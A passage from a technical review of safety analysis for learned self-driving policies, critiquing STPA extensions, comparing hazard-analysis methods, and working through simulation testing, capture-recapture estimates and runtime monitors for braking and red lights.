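Kou and colleagues claim that with only traditional STPA, which focuses on the system in operation, "the majority of these UCAs [unsafe control actions] would remain undetected". In one sense this is true by definition, because 11 of the 14 entries belong to stages before deployment, and an analysis restricted to the driving car doesn't cover what developers do. The more important question is whether ordinary STPA would find the same problems but classify them as causes.

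Control-loop hazard analysis can in principle trace an unsafe control action to the training data. Leveson and Thomas count development processes among the means of controlling safety, and they tell analysts to consider design errors and inadequate requirements as causes of unsafe control actions. An analyst who has written "the policy commands no braking while debris lies ahead" must then ask why. Anyone familiar with machine learning would soon suggest that the training data contained too little debris, which is also the first causal scenario that Kou and colleagues give for small obstacles.

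Lathi and Dingli (2026), in *PlusAI Safety Analysis Framework (SAF)*, describe this approach at PlusAI, a developer of self-driving trucks. In their example, a truck brakes hard on a clear motorway for an empty plastic bag. The unsafe control action, braking unnecessarily, occurs in ordinary operation. They trace it to a perception module that mistakes the bag for a solid obstacle, and they separate this weakness from the triggering condition (the bag) and the situation that makes braking dangerous (a car close behind). They derive a requirement that perception distinguish light debris from real obstacles, which engineers can use to choose training cases and simulation tests. The example is a company's illustration of its own method and relies on a named perception module, but it shows how the analysis can guide the choice of training data without treating training as a control loop.

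The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that analysts usually do not look that far back. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with machine learning. By their classification, 29 of these model only the system in operation, and two also model its development. A diagram with a box for each development stage would remind analysts to examine those stages, which most of them skip.

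Measuring how much the reminder helps would require giving two teams the same system description and the same amount of time, letting only one use UniSTPA, and comparing the problems they list, whether as actions or as causes. Kou and colleagues did not run this comparison, and they themselves both wrote the list and judged what others would have missed.

### The earlier extension, DeepSTPA

UniSTPA is less new than Kou and colleagues suggest. They write that all current methods treat deep networks as black boxes, but two years earlier Qi and colleagues had proposed DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for the stages of development and for the layers inside a network.

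Their example is an automatic emergency brake controlled by a deep Q-network. The network estimates the future reward from each possible action, and the system normally picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose braking is really worth 10 and coasting 8. If the network estimates braking at 7 and coasting correctly at 8, the car coasts.

Qi and colleagues discuss five unsafe control actions. One, a wrong signal from the brake component, comes from ordinary STPA. Two concern developers, who may define the reward incompletely or choose the wrong training settings. The other two lie inside the network. A layer may scan the image too coarsely and lose detail, or the estimated reward may differ from the true one, as in the example. Qi and colleagues present these two as possible reasons for the wrong signal, so ordinary STPA would class them as causes.

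Analyzing individual layers produces rather general advice. For the error in estimated reward, the four requirements are to vary the training data, balance trying new actions against using known ones, replay past experience during training, and add intermediate rewards. These are standard techniques, and the researchers' description of the training stage already includes a buffer for replaying experience. They do not test whether a layer in a trained network loses the detail it needs.

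Qi and colleagues compare DeepSTPA with ordinary STPA, but the comparison is weak. The baseline is a published emergency-brake analysis by other researchers, while the learned controller in the DeepSTPA analysis comes from a different paper. Qi and colleagues also rate the results themselves, judging that ordinary STPA identifies hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively", though DeepSTPA takes more time and is more complex. Each added box in the diagram gives the analyst more actions to consider, so a longer list was almost certain. The comparison does not address whether the extra entries would prevent any accidents.

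### Policies without named modules

Kou and colleagues limit UniSTPA to modular policies. Three of their 14 unsafe control actions concern the training of a particular module: perception, navigation, or prediction and planning. These three do not apply to a monolithic policy, which has no such modules. An analyst can still examine the choice of scenes, the tests and the takeover prompt, so the extension of the analysis across the policy's life cycle still applies, but most of its extension to the policy's internals does not. Thomas's more detailed questions have the same problem, because they separate how a controller interprets its inputs, what state it assigns to the world and how it then decides.

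Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, divide the task instead of the network. They trained a single network to fly a simulated delivery drone and split its mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing. For each phase, the analyst lists unsafe actions and looks for their causes by disturbing the flight and recording what happens. A motorway journey could similarly be divided into joining, following, changing lanes and leaving.

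In obstacle-avoidance tests by Senczyszyn and colleagues, the drone got past a single tree on every flight in still air and in wind of 2.25 metres per second. Its success rate was 95 per cent at 4.5 metres per second, 55 per cent at 9 and 40 per cent at 18. They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second.

That conclusion goes too far. Even in still air, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, which the analysis defines as a hazard. The samples are also small. If each wind level had 20 flights, as the plotted levels did, then 95 per cent means one failure, and the true failure rate could be as high as about 22 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Unlike UniSTPA, the method measures a link between a condition and a failure. But the link is a correlation with wind, and the researchers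 acknowledge that it gives little insight into why the network makes its decisions. They also cannot guarantee that they will find every loss scenario, as they state.

Recent driving models include *vision-language-action models*, which take text as well as camera images and produce driving actions, often with an explanation in words. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, analyse one such model, SimLingo, in the CARLA driving simulator. They start from HARA (hazard analysis and risk assessment) rather than STPA. HARA is a standard method in the car industry that rates how severe, how likely and how controllable each hazardous event is.

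They define five functions, including rejecting dangerous instructions, and consider how each could fail in nine situations, such as overtaking, stopping and reversing. For example, a passenger might tell the car to reverse while a pedestrian is behind it. The same instruction is harmless on an empty road, so they extend HARA with "safe events", in which the car should obey. In STPA terms, the passenger is a second controller, which UniSTPA's motorway case does not have. None of the nine situations describes light or weather, so an analyst would have to add conditions such as low sun and fog.

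In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) measure failures directly rather than working from a list of causes. They tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters, on 15,968 pairs of a driving clip and a disturbance. When the disturbance changed the model's explanation, the errors fell into six bands of severity. Two disturbances with the same average error could therefore differ in how often they caused severe failures, which a causal scenario does not show. Their figures apply to the disturbances they chose and give little indication of how often a car would meet them on the road.

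### What a case analysis establishes

The takeover chain is good evidence that a failure path is plausible. It fits what engineers know about such cars, and each step gives them something to inspect, such as the delay between the monitor and the driver interface. The UniSTPA case also shows that analysts can apply STPA to a modular end-to-end driver and trace requirements back to hazards. This traceability is useful even when the analysis is unfinished, because a reviewer can see that the traffic-signal hazard has no requirement.

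Kou and colleagues present a selection of 14 entries and give no causes for eight of them. A claim of completeness would need much more, and filling in every row would still not prove that the list is complete.

STPA also leaves out how often failures occur. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method and deliberately keep likelihood out of the search for unsafe control actions, which prevents analysts from dismissing a danger because it seems improbable. But the table would have the same row for an insensitive domain monitor whether it missed one fog bank in ten or one in a million. Kou and colleagues leave quantitative methods to future work.

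Experiments are needed to show whether a mitigation works. Senczyszyn and colleagues went further than Kou and colleagues by adding training in stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but they do not report the results. Guan and colleagues point out that most public evidence on end-to-end driving consists of benchmark scores. A better overall score does not show whether a particular hazard has become rarer. A direct test of the takeover prompt would send the car into simulated fog with the old monitor and with the new one, and count the timely and unnecessary prompts from each.

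## Tests of what an analysis misses

People who write a hazard list cannot easily judge what it lacks, and Kou and colleagues relied only on their own judgement of what other analysts would have missed. A better test is to have another team analyse the same system, or to analyse it again with another method, and compare the lists. Engineers can also search a simulator for scenes in which the car crashes, then check whether the list covers those crashes.

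### Student teams with three methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. The students knew embedded software moderately well but had little experience of safety analysis. They worked in three teams of seven on three systems: train door control, anti-lock braking and aircraft collision avoidance. Each team used a different method on each system, so that across the teams each method was used once on every system. The teams had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each task.

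The teams reported software safety requirements rather than hazards. An example for the train might be that the software must not open the doors while the train is moving. The table gives averages over the three systems.

| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of all reported types of requirement | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
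| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call FMEA and fault trees more efficient than STPA because STPA took the longest, but they measured efficiency by time alone. Dividing the average share by the average time gives about 23 per cent of the reported requirements per hour for STPA, 21 per cent for FMEA and 16 per cent for fault trees.

The shares in the first column add to 100 per cent, which suggests that the total is the sum of the three lists. The figures therefore measure how much each team wrote compared with the other two. If all three teams had missed half of the necessary requirements, the shares could have been the same. The differences between the methods are statistically significant, but they come from only nine team reports. Those reports are also not independent, because a long list from one team lowers the shares of the others.

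A count of requirements also does not show whether they are correct. *A controlled experiment on component fault trees* measured correctness. Its 18 participants, from industry and academia, built ordinary fault trees and component fault trees, which divide the tree into parts that match the system's components. The numbers of correct and incorrect solutions did not differ significantly between the two methods. Because the experiment compared two versions of fault tree analysis, it does not settle whether STPA's longer lists are also better.

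### One braking system, analysed twice

Earlier comparisons had mostly favoured STPA. Fleming and colleagues, for example, studied a procedure for aircraft changing altitude over oceans and found 19 safety requirements missing from two official analyses. But in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues point out that people involved in developing STPA had carried out such comparisons. Sulaman and colleagues ran their own comparison on a forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond.

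Sulaman first analysed the system with STPA. Beer, who had 20 years of industry experience, then applied FMEA to the same documents without looking at the STPA results. They roughly estimated that both analyses took about the same time. The STPA list had 22 hazards and the FMEA list had 21, with 30 distinct hazards across the two.

Sulaman and colleagues count 13 hazards as common to both lists, but their table pairs 11 STPA entries with 13 FMEA entries, because two STPA entries are broad enough to match two FMEA entries each. STPA alone produced 11 other entries, and FMEA alone produced 8. Three of the STPA-only entries concern unnecessary automatic braking, which is dangerous if another car follows closely. The FMEA-only entries include an operating system that performs badly and an attacker who imitates a sensor.

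Matching the entries also took judgement. STPA has an entry for incorrect input from the object detection system, and FMEA has one for erroneous radar and camera data. These look like the same problem, but the table lists them as two hazards, each found by only one method.

Neither analysis found a hazard caused by human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that this is because the system involves too little human input. But according to their description of the system, which both analysts had, a driver who presses the brake pedal during automatic braking deactivates the system for that situation. If the driver presses too gently, the car may brake less than it would have on its own. Neither analyst listed this hazard, although both were experienced and they used different methods.

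Because each method had only one analyst, the study cannot separate the effects of the methods from those of the analysts. It does not support the clear lead STPA had among the Stuttgart students, since the lists were almost equally long and had a similar mix of software and component hazards. The STPA list did describe causes in more detail, particularly for delayed or missing signals. For a maker, the more useful result is that a second analysis raised the number of known hazards from about 20 to 30.

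### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between two lists can also give an estimate of how many hazards are on neither. Biologists use this method, *capture-recapture*, to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of the next catch carries a mark.

Suppose that one team finds 40 hazards in a driving policy and another team, working separately, finds 30. They have 20 in common. The second team has therefore found 20 of the first team's 40 hazards, or half. If it also found half of all hazards, its 30 are half of the total, so the total is 60. In general, the estimate is

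*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of hazards on both. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so about 10 are still missing. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone makes the total uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 50 to 70.

The estimate assumes that a hazard on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second, but some hazards are easier to find than others. Suppose 18 of the 20 hazards on both lists are so obvious that any team would list them, such as a missed red light. Among the less obvious hazards, the first team found 22 and the second 12, with only 2 in common, which gives an estimate of 22 × 12/2 = 132. Adding the 18 obvious ones makes the total 150, so 100 hazards are missing instead of 10. The figure of 132 is very rough because it depends on two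 shared hazards, but it shows the direction of the error. Obvious hazards increase the overlap and so lower the estimate, even though finding them is no evidence that the teams found the harder ones.

The estimate will instead be too high if one team concentrates on sensors and the other on the driver, because their findings will overlap little. Two teams that read the same documents and took the same training are more likely to have findings that overlap too much.

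We can try this on the braking system. If FMEA entries that match the same STPA entry count as one, FMEA lists 19 hazards, STPA lists 22, and 11 appear in both. The estimated total is 22 × 19/11 = 38. The two lists contain 30 distinct hazards, so an estimated 8 are missing from both. If the two entries on object detection also count as a match, the estimated total falls to about 35 and the known hazards to 29, so this one decision about wording lowers the number missing from 8 to about 6. If both analysts tend to overlook human error, hazards like the driver's gentle braking hardly affect the estimate.

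Capture-recapture is therefore best used to warn that an analysis is incomplete. Low overlap between the hazards that careful teams find is good evidence that many are missing, but high overlap does not show that the list is complete, because the teams may only have thought alike. The method also counts trivial and deadly hazards equally, as does the Good-Turing estimate for events on the road.

### Hazard lists drafted by language models

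A maker that retrains its policy every month would have to repeat its hazard analysis just as often, which is one reason for interest in language models that draft the analysis. In *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data*, a doctoral thesis written with Volvo Cars, Nouri (2026) proposes using several language models together to carry out HARA, the car industry's standard hazard analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a position paper with a worked demonstration, argues that such help could make hazard analysis a routine step in building any product that uses machine learning.

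How well a draft analysis scores depends on what it is compared with. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested their free software on STPA models that engineers and researchers had built for real systems, and they report high accuracy. Agreement with an existing analysis shows that a language model can reproduce what people wrote. But if those people had omitted a condition such as low sun, a language model that also omitted it would lose no marks, and one that included it might lose some.

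*SAFARI* (2026) uses a much larger reference set of 3,000 anonymised HARA cases from industry. In one task, a language model receives a structured driving scenario and must describe the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. The benchmark also tests whether models can rate severity, exposure and controllability. The ISO 26262 standard uses these three ratings to assign an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), which runs from A to D and determines how strict the development process must be. The assignment is a fixed lookup, so an error in one rating can change the level. For example, if an event has the highest severity and exposure ratings, rating it as normally controllable instead of difficult to control lowers the level from D to C.

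A program can check the ratings against the reference answer, but the written descriptions have to be interpreted. *SAFARI* uses a second language model to judge them against the reference answer, and experts validated that model's judgements. Without this validation, the method would be open to a common-cause failure, because both language models may accept the same mistake. The tested models did worst at interpreting a hazard in its context and judging whether people could still control the situation.

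*SAFARI* includes the scenario in the question, so it does not test whether a model would have thought of that scenario. A model can correctly describe what happens when low sun hides a red signal without showing that it would have included that case in the analysis. For an end-to-end policy, identifying such cases is harder than describing them.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents an STPA tool built on a language model and applies it to itself. The analysis lists 13 losses, 15 hazards and 156 possible unsafe control actions. All 156 have a linked hazard and a safety constraint, but that is little evidence of whether any hazards are missing. Ordinary software creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe control action, then derives a constraint from each slot unless the language model marks it as not applicable. As in any STPA table, a control action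 missing from the diagram gets no slot.

The model marked none of the 156 slots as not applicable, whereas about half of the cells in Sulaman's STPA table for the braking system are marked that way. A model that finds a danger in every slot gives engineers more text to review, which may make the serious entries harder to spot. In the same study, models from five vendors analysed three hardware systems, and their thoroughness differed by more than a factor of three, so the choice of model can matter more than the choice between FMEA and STPA did in the Stuttgart experiment.

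An engineer could treat two language models as two teams and apply capture-recapture to their hazard lists. But the models were probably trained on much of the same text, so they will tend to list the same well-known hazards, and the estimate of the total number of hazards will be too low.

### Searching for a crash

Simulation can find failures that nobody thought of beforehand. Engineers choose what can vary in a scene, and a search program looks for a combination of values that makes the policy fail. In *falsification*, the program searches for a violation of a stated rule, such as "the car does not hit the vehicle ahead".

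In one motorway scene, another car cuts in and brakes. Engineers let a program vary the gap when the car cuts in, from 10 to 40 metres, and how hard it brakes. They can score how close each run came to a crash by the smallest distance between the cars. The program first runs a few random scenes, in which the smallest distances are 22, 15 and 9 metres. It then tries scenes similar to the 9-metre run, with a slightly shorter gap or harder braking, and keeps whichever brings the cars closest. It repeats this until the distance reaches zero or the computing time runs out.

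The score gives the program a direction. If it recorded only "crash" or "no crash", all three random runs would look the same. But a learned policy can also fail without approaching failure gradually. In Ghalan and colleagues' verification study, for instance, the calculated steering error in low sun peaked at an intermediate strength. A program that only made the light steadily worse could miss this peak.

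Falsification often finds unlikely crashes, such as one caused by three other drivers swerving at once. *Adaptive stress testing*, first developed for aircraft collision avoidance, searches for the most likely failure instead. At each time step, the search program chooses a small disturbance, such as harder braking by the car ahead. It receives a reward if the run ends in a crash and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance. Over many runs, it learns which sequences of disturbances cause a crash with the lowest total penalty.

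The penalty for a disturbance is based on its probability. If braking is normally distributed, a deviation of *k* standard deviations has a penalty of *k*²/2. Suppose the policy crashes when the car ahead brakes 4 standard deviations harder than usual for one step, which has a penalty of 8. It also crashes when that car brakes 2 standard deviations harder than usual for three steps, which has a total penalty of 3 × 2 = 6. If the steps are independent, the longer, milder sequence is e², or about 7.4, times as likely, so engineers should deal with it first.

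### From crashes to a crash rate

A search that targets crashes will find far more of them than ordinary traffic would produce. *Importance sampling* corrects for this. The tester simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur in real traffic, then weights each crash by the real probability of its conditions divided by their probability in the test.

Suppose the sun stands directly behind the signal in 1 of 10,000 approaches to a red light. The tester simulates 1,000 approaches and puts the sun there in 500 of them. The policy runs the light in 100 of those 500 and in none of the others. Each failure gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or 2 in 100,000 approaches. With ordinary sampling, the tester would need about 5 million approaches to see 100 failures.

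This gain depends on knowing which conditions are dangerous. Suppose the policy also runs every light hidden by a lorry. A lorry hides the light in 1 of 1,000 approaches, but the tester includes a hidden light in only 1 of 100,000 test runs. A thousand test runs will almost certainly contain none, and the estimate will stay at 2 in 100,000, although the true rate is about 102 in 100,000. If a hidden light does appear, that one failure gets a weight of 100 and the estimate jumps to about 10 per cent. In *adaptive* importance sampling, the program uses the failures it has already found to decide where to sample next. This reduces the risk of badly chosen samples, but it works best near those failures.

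Any error in the assumed real-world probabilities also carries over to the estimate. If the sun is behind the signal ten times as often as the tester assumed, the failure rate from that cause is ten times the estimate.

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha used adaptive importance sampling in 2019 to test openpilot, a commercial driver-assistance system from comma.ai that combined a learned vision network with conventional control software. They treated the system as a black box, so they needed no knowledge of the network inside. They used a model of ordinary traffic to estimate the probability of an accident, and ranked the failures they found. Comma.ai has since retrained the network many times, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the study showed that outsiders can estimate a crash rate for a partly learned driving system without the maker's help.

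### Adversarial tests of end-to-end policies

Many recent tests put the policy among vehicles that behave aggressively or unexpectedly. *FocalAD* (2025) gives collision rates for several end-to-end planners on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and on an adversarial counterpart called Adv-nuSc. The planners include UniAD and VAD, two well-known research policies that keep internal representations of the scene, and FocalAD, the paper's own design.

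| Policy | Collision rate, ordinary traffic | Collision rate, adversarial traffic | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.26% | 7.05% | 27-fold |
| UniAD | 0.63% | 3.95% | 6-fold |
| FocalAD | 0.09% | 0.97% | 11-fold |

*FocalAD* claims that its own planner's collision rate increased the least, but its figures show that UniAD's rate rose by a smaller factor. FocalAD still has the lowest collision rate in both kinds of traffic. The table also shows that results in ordinary traffic can mislead, since VAD's collision rate is less than half of UniAD's on nuScenes but considerably higher than UniAD's on Adv-nuSc.

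Closed-loop tests can also reveal failures that do not appear in ordinary traffic. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) ran UniAD and VAD with and without adversarial vehicles. In one example, both policies passed when the surrounding traffic drove steadily. With an adversarial vehicle at a junction, VAD made no attempt to avoid it and crashed.

*CriticalScenes* (2026) uses NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test with realistic images that puts another vehicle on a collision course with the car. Two end-to-end policies, UniAD and SparseDrive, crashed in 66.7 per cent and 52.7 per cent of runs respectively. UniAD's collision rate was 90.2 per cent with an oncoming vehicle, 76.8 per cent with one from the side and 33.1 per cent with a stationary one.

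*CriticalScenes* also tried to repair UniAD by training it on generated critical scenes, which improved its open-loop results much more than its closed-loop results. In open-loop tests on such scenes, three seconds ahead, the average distance between the planned path and the reference path fell from 16.77 to 1.99 metres, and the collision rate fell from 9.64 to 3.63 per cent. In the closed-loop test, the collision rate fell only from 66.7 to 65.2 per cent. It fell to 23.1 per cent for stationary vehicles, but rose to 94.0 per cent for oncoming vehicles and 78.4 per cent for vehicles coming from the side. Retraining on scenes similar to a known failure thus did not remove the failure, and may have made related failures slightly worse.

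These percentages are not crash rates on the road, because drivers rarely meet a vehicle on a collision course and the tests do not weight their scenes by how often they occur. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, 2026) reports a collision hit rate of 90.79 per cent, which is not a road crash rate either. It uses two language models to direct its search. One writes scenes for the CARLA simulator, and the other gives it new advice whenever the search stops making progress. The hit rate measures how well the search causes crashes, so a better search would raise it even if the car were just as safe.

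### What a simulated crash proves

A crash in a simulator proves that one version of the policy fails in one scene in that simulator. A single crash is enough to disprove a rule such as "the car never hits a vehicle that cuts in". Engineers can replay the scene, change one thing at a time and look for the cause, which makes a known failure more useful than a collision rate.

A crash found by a search may not be the policy's fault. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that a search should look for crashes that the policy could and should have avoided. Suppose the policy's car is following another, both at 30 metres per second, and the car in front brakes as hard as it can. If the policy's car brakes equally hard half a second later, it needs a gap of at least 15 metres to avoid a crash. If the search sets the gap at 10 metres,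 braking alone cannot prevent the crash, and the result is little evidence about the policy. At 20 metres, the same braking would prevent it. A search that rewards every crash equally will drift towards gaps of 10 metres, because crashes are easiest to cause there.

An unsuccessful search is weaker evidence. It covers only the factors the engineers allowed to vary, so a search over gaps and braking cannot reveal a problem with low sun. Even within those factors, the search may miss a small region of failure. If one scene in a million causes a crash, 10,000 random runs have only a 1 per cent chance of including one. If 10,000 random runs produce no crash, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that at most about 3 in 10,000 scenes of that kind cause a crash. The rule does not apply to a search that chooses each scene based on the last, because its runs are not random samples.

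The simulator limits how far either result applies to real driving. If it draws shadows with edges that are too sharp, a network may brake for a shadow it would ignore on the road. If it does not reproduce glare in the camera lens, no search will find the cases where low sun hides a signal. The behaviour of other drivers matters just as much. Guan and colleagues distinguish reactive simulation from non-reactive tests, in which the surrounding traffic does not respond to the car. When the policy brakes for a good reason in a non-reactive test, a recorded car behind may drive into it, although a real driver would have slowed down.

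Some newer simulators are neural networks, called world models, that predict how a scene will develop. They can produce realistic video, but the cars in it may still move unrealistically. Guan and colleagues list the validation of world models among the field's open problems. Until a maker has shown that its simulator responds as its real cars do, it should repeat an important simulated failure on a test track before drawing conclusions about the road. It has no similar way to check failures that the simulator cannot produce.

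### Checking the list against the crashes

The most direct test of a hazard analysis would combine both approaches. One team writes a list of hazards and seals it. Without seeing the list, a second team searches a simulator for avoidable crashes and sorts them by cause. The engineers then count how many of those causes are on the list.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared lists only with other lists, as did Sulaman and colleagues. Senczyszyn and colleagues connected STPA with simulated flights of their drone, but they used the flights to look for causes of unsafe actions that the analyst had already listed. Because the list guided the search, the flights were a poor test of what the list lacked.

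The result would depend heavily on what counts as a match. Kou and colleagues' hazard "unsafe distance to other road users" covers almost any collision, so their list would score close to 100 per cent if matched at the level of hazards. It would score poorly at the level of unsafe control actions, because it has no entries for wrong steering or braking commands in particular situations. A fair test would fix the level of detail beforehand. Li and colleagues' countermeasure test for new failures could also be used here. An entry would then match only if the measure it led to would have prevented the crash.

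Suppose the analysis lists 40 causes and the search finds 25, of which 15 are on the list. The analysis has caught 60 per cent of what the search found. Capture-recapture gives an estimated total of 40 × 25/15, or about 67 causes, of which 50 are known. A search program and a team of analysts are less likely to miss the same causes than two teams with the same training, so this estimate may be more reliable than one from two teams' lists. But the engineers still decide what the simulator contains. If it doesn't include a driver, for example, the search cannot find a case where the driver fails to notice a takeover prompt.

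## Deriving runtime monitors from a hazard analysis

Once engineers have found a hazard, by analysis or in a simulated crash, they can retrain the policy to try to make it rarer, and they can also build a runtime monitor for it. To build the monitor, they have to turn a hazard such as "the policy commands no braking while the light is red" into a test that a computer can run many times a second on signals available in the car. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) observe in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* that engineers often skip this step and monitor whatever information is available, or rely on their own judgement.

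### From a loss to a response

*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) derives monitors from an STPA of an automatic emergency brake modeled in the simulation program Simulink. Radar and a camera measure the distance and relative speed of the most important object ahead, such as a car or a pedestrian. As the car gets closer to the object, the brake controller first warns the driver and then brakes in three stages. It also sends the speed controller a status number, which is 1 or 2 for partial braking and 3 for full braking. The speed controller should release the throttle whenever this number is not zero.

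| Step | In the braking example |
|---|---|
| Loss | A collision injures or kills someone |
| Hazard | The car is too close to the object ahead |
| Unsafe control action | The speed controller keeps the throttle open while the emergency brake is active |
| Causal factor | The speed controller's program ignores the braking status |
| Safety constraint | The speed controller must release the throttle when the status is not zero |
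| Checkable property | At every moment when the status is 1, 2 or 3, the throttle is released |
| Place of the monitor | At the speed controller, which has both signals |
| Response | Left open by Gautham and colleagues; the monitor could cut the throttle itself |

The steps down to the causal factor are ordinary STPA. Gautham and colleagues then write constraints for the whole car, each controller and each component. The constraint "The car must always maintain a safe distance" applies to the whole car and does not specify which signals to compare. The component constraint in the table specifies two signals, so a program can check it.

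### Writing the property

Gautham and colleagues write their properties in the *event calculus*, a logical notation for what happens and what is true at a given time. The throttle property is

Happens(AEBstatus = 1 ∨ 2 ∨ 3, *T*) ⇒ HoldsAt(ThrottleRelease, *T*).

∨ means "or", and ⇒ means "implies". At each time step *T*, the monitor reads the status and the throttle. For example, it reports a violation if the status is 2 and the throttle is open. If the status is 0, the property is satisfied regardless of the throttle.

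This check is much easier than formally verifying a network, because the monitor evaluates only the values that actually occur. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that runtime monitoring, like formal verification, checks a system against specifications fixed in advance, but does so while the system operates. The disadvantage is that it finds a violation only when one occurs on the road.

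Taken literally, the throttle property requires the throttle to close the instant braking starts. A real throttle takes a moment to close, so the monitor would raise a false alarm at the start of every braking manoeuvre. *Signal temporal logic*, another notation, lets engineers set a time limit for closing the throttle, such as 0.1 seconds.

Software can do part of the translation. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo et al., 2020) describes a NASA project for unmanned aircraft in which a tool converts requirements written in restricted English into temporal logic. The project then generates monitors from the formulas. This reduces the risk of translation mistakes, but any error in the requirement itself would carry over into the monitor.

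### Why the place of the monitor matters

The throttle can stay open during braking for at least three reasons, and Gautham and colleagues write a property for each.

| Cause | Property | Place of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The speed controller ignores the status | The throttle is released whenever the status is 1, 2 or 3 | Speed controller |
| The status message arrives late | Successive messages arrive less than a set time apart | Data network |
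| The brake controller does not update the status | The status is not zero whenever deceleration exceeds a set value | Brake controller |

They then simulated the last cause by injecting a fault into the status signal. The car braked and accelerated at the same time, and after 4 seconds the distance to the object ahead had fallen to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4 metres. The monitor at the brake controller detected the fault well before the distance became unsafe. The other two monitors did not detect it, because a status of zero satisfies the property at the speed controller even if the throttle is open, and the network was delivering its messages on time, although their content was wrong.

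In another run, an attacker's messages delayed the distance and speed data sent to the brake controller. The network monitor detected the delay first. A monitor at the brake controller detected it later by checking a property that requires the car to be slowing whenever the time to collision is shorter than the time needed to stop.

These runs are good evidence that a monitor in the wrong place can miss a fault completely, but weaker evidence about the coverage of the whole set, because each monitor was tested on a fault of the kind its designers had in mind. Gautham and colleagues do not count false alarms. They also do not simulate a response to the alarms, so the distance still fell to 1.9 metres in the run where a monitor gave early warning. The monitor for the deceleration property should use the deceleration that the brake controller commands, because if it uses the car's measured deceleration,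 a driver who brakes hard will set it off even when the emergency brake is idle.

End-to-end policies have fewer places to attach monitors. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) cites research on autonomous aircraft that recommends giving monitors access to the whole system and matching the monitored properties to the system's hierarchy. A modular policy has some of this hierarchy, but with a monolithic policy, engineers can easily check only the inputs, the output and the timing.

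### A monitor for red lights

Kou and colleagues list a wrong response to traffic signals as a hazard but derive no requirement from it. The same procedure can fill this gap, starting from the unsafe control action at the junction: the policy plans no stop although the light is red and the car can still stop at the line. The constraint is that the policy must plan a stop in this situation, which gives the property

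Red(*t*) and *d*(*t*) ≥ *s*(*t*) ⇒ StopPlanned(*t*),

where *d* is the distance to the stop line and *s* is the distance the car needs to stop, including all delays.

"StopPlanned" needs a definition because a planned path may cover only three seconds. A car that brakes gently from 15 metres per second, at 3 metres per second squared, takes five seconds to stop, so a good path can end while the car is still moving. The monitor can check that the path stays short of the line and leaves the car enough room to stop before it. If the car starts 45 metres from the line, the three-second path covers 31.5 metres and ends with the car moving at 6 metres per second, 13.5 metres from the line. Braking at 6 metres per second squared would then stop the car in 3 metres, so the path passes.

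The monitor needs four signals.

| Signal | Possible source | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the light for the car's lane | A separate detector, or a radio message from the traffic light | A second camera may face the same sun, and many traffic lights send no messages |
| Distance to the stop line | Map and the car's position | An error of 2 metres uses up 2 metres of braking distance |
| Speed | Wheel sensors | Wheels can slip |
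| Planned path | The policy's output | A policy that outputs only pedal and steering commands provides no path |

The traffic light's colour is the hardest input to obtain independently, since radar and lidar do not measure it. Engineers therefore have to decide what the monitor should do when its detector cannot identify the colour. If the monitor treats "unknown" as "not red", glare can disable both the policy and the monitor at once. If it treats "unknown" as red, the car will stop at green lights whenever the sun is low.

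A better response is to slow down early. The map shows that a signal is coming, so the car can reduce its speed until it has a valid reading. At 8 metres per second, with a half-second delay, the car needs only 9.3 metres to stop, so the detector has much longer to find the lamp.

### The time budget

Suppose the monitor checks the path every 0.1 seconds and responds after three violations in a row. In the worst case, the violation begins just after a check, so the monitor detects the third violation 0.3 seconds later. The table gives the distance for a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), assuming it keeps this speed until the brakes have built up pressure.

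| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Three checks | 0.3 s | 4.5 m |
| Brake build-up | 0.2 s | 3 m |
| Braking at 6 m/s² | 2.5 s | 18.75 m |
| Total | 3.0 s | 26.25 m |

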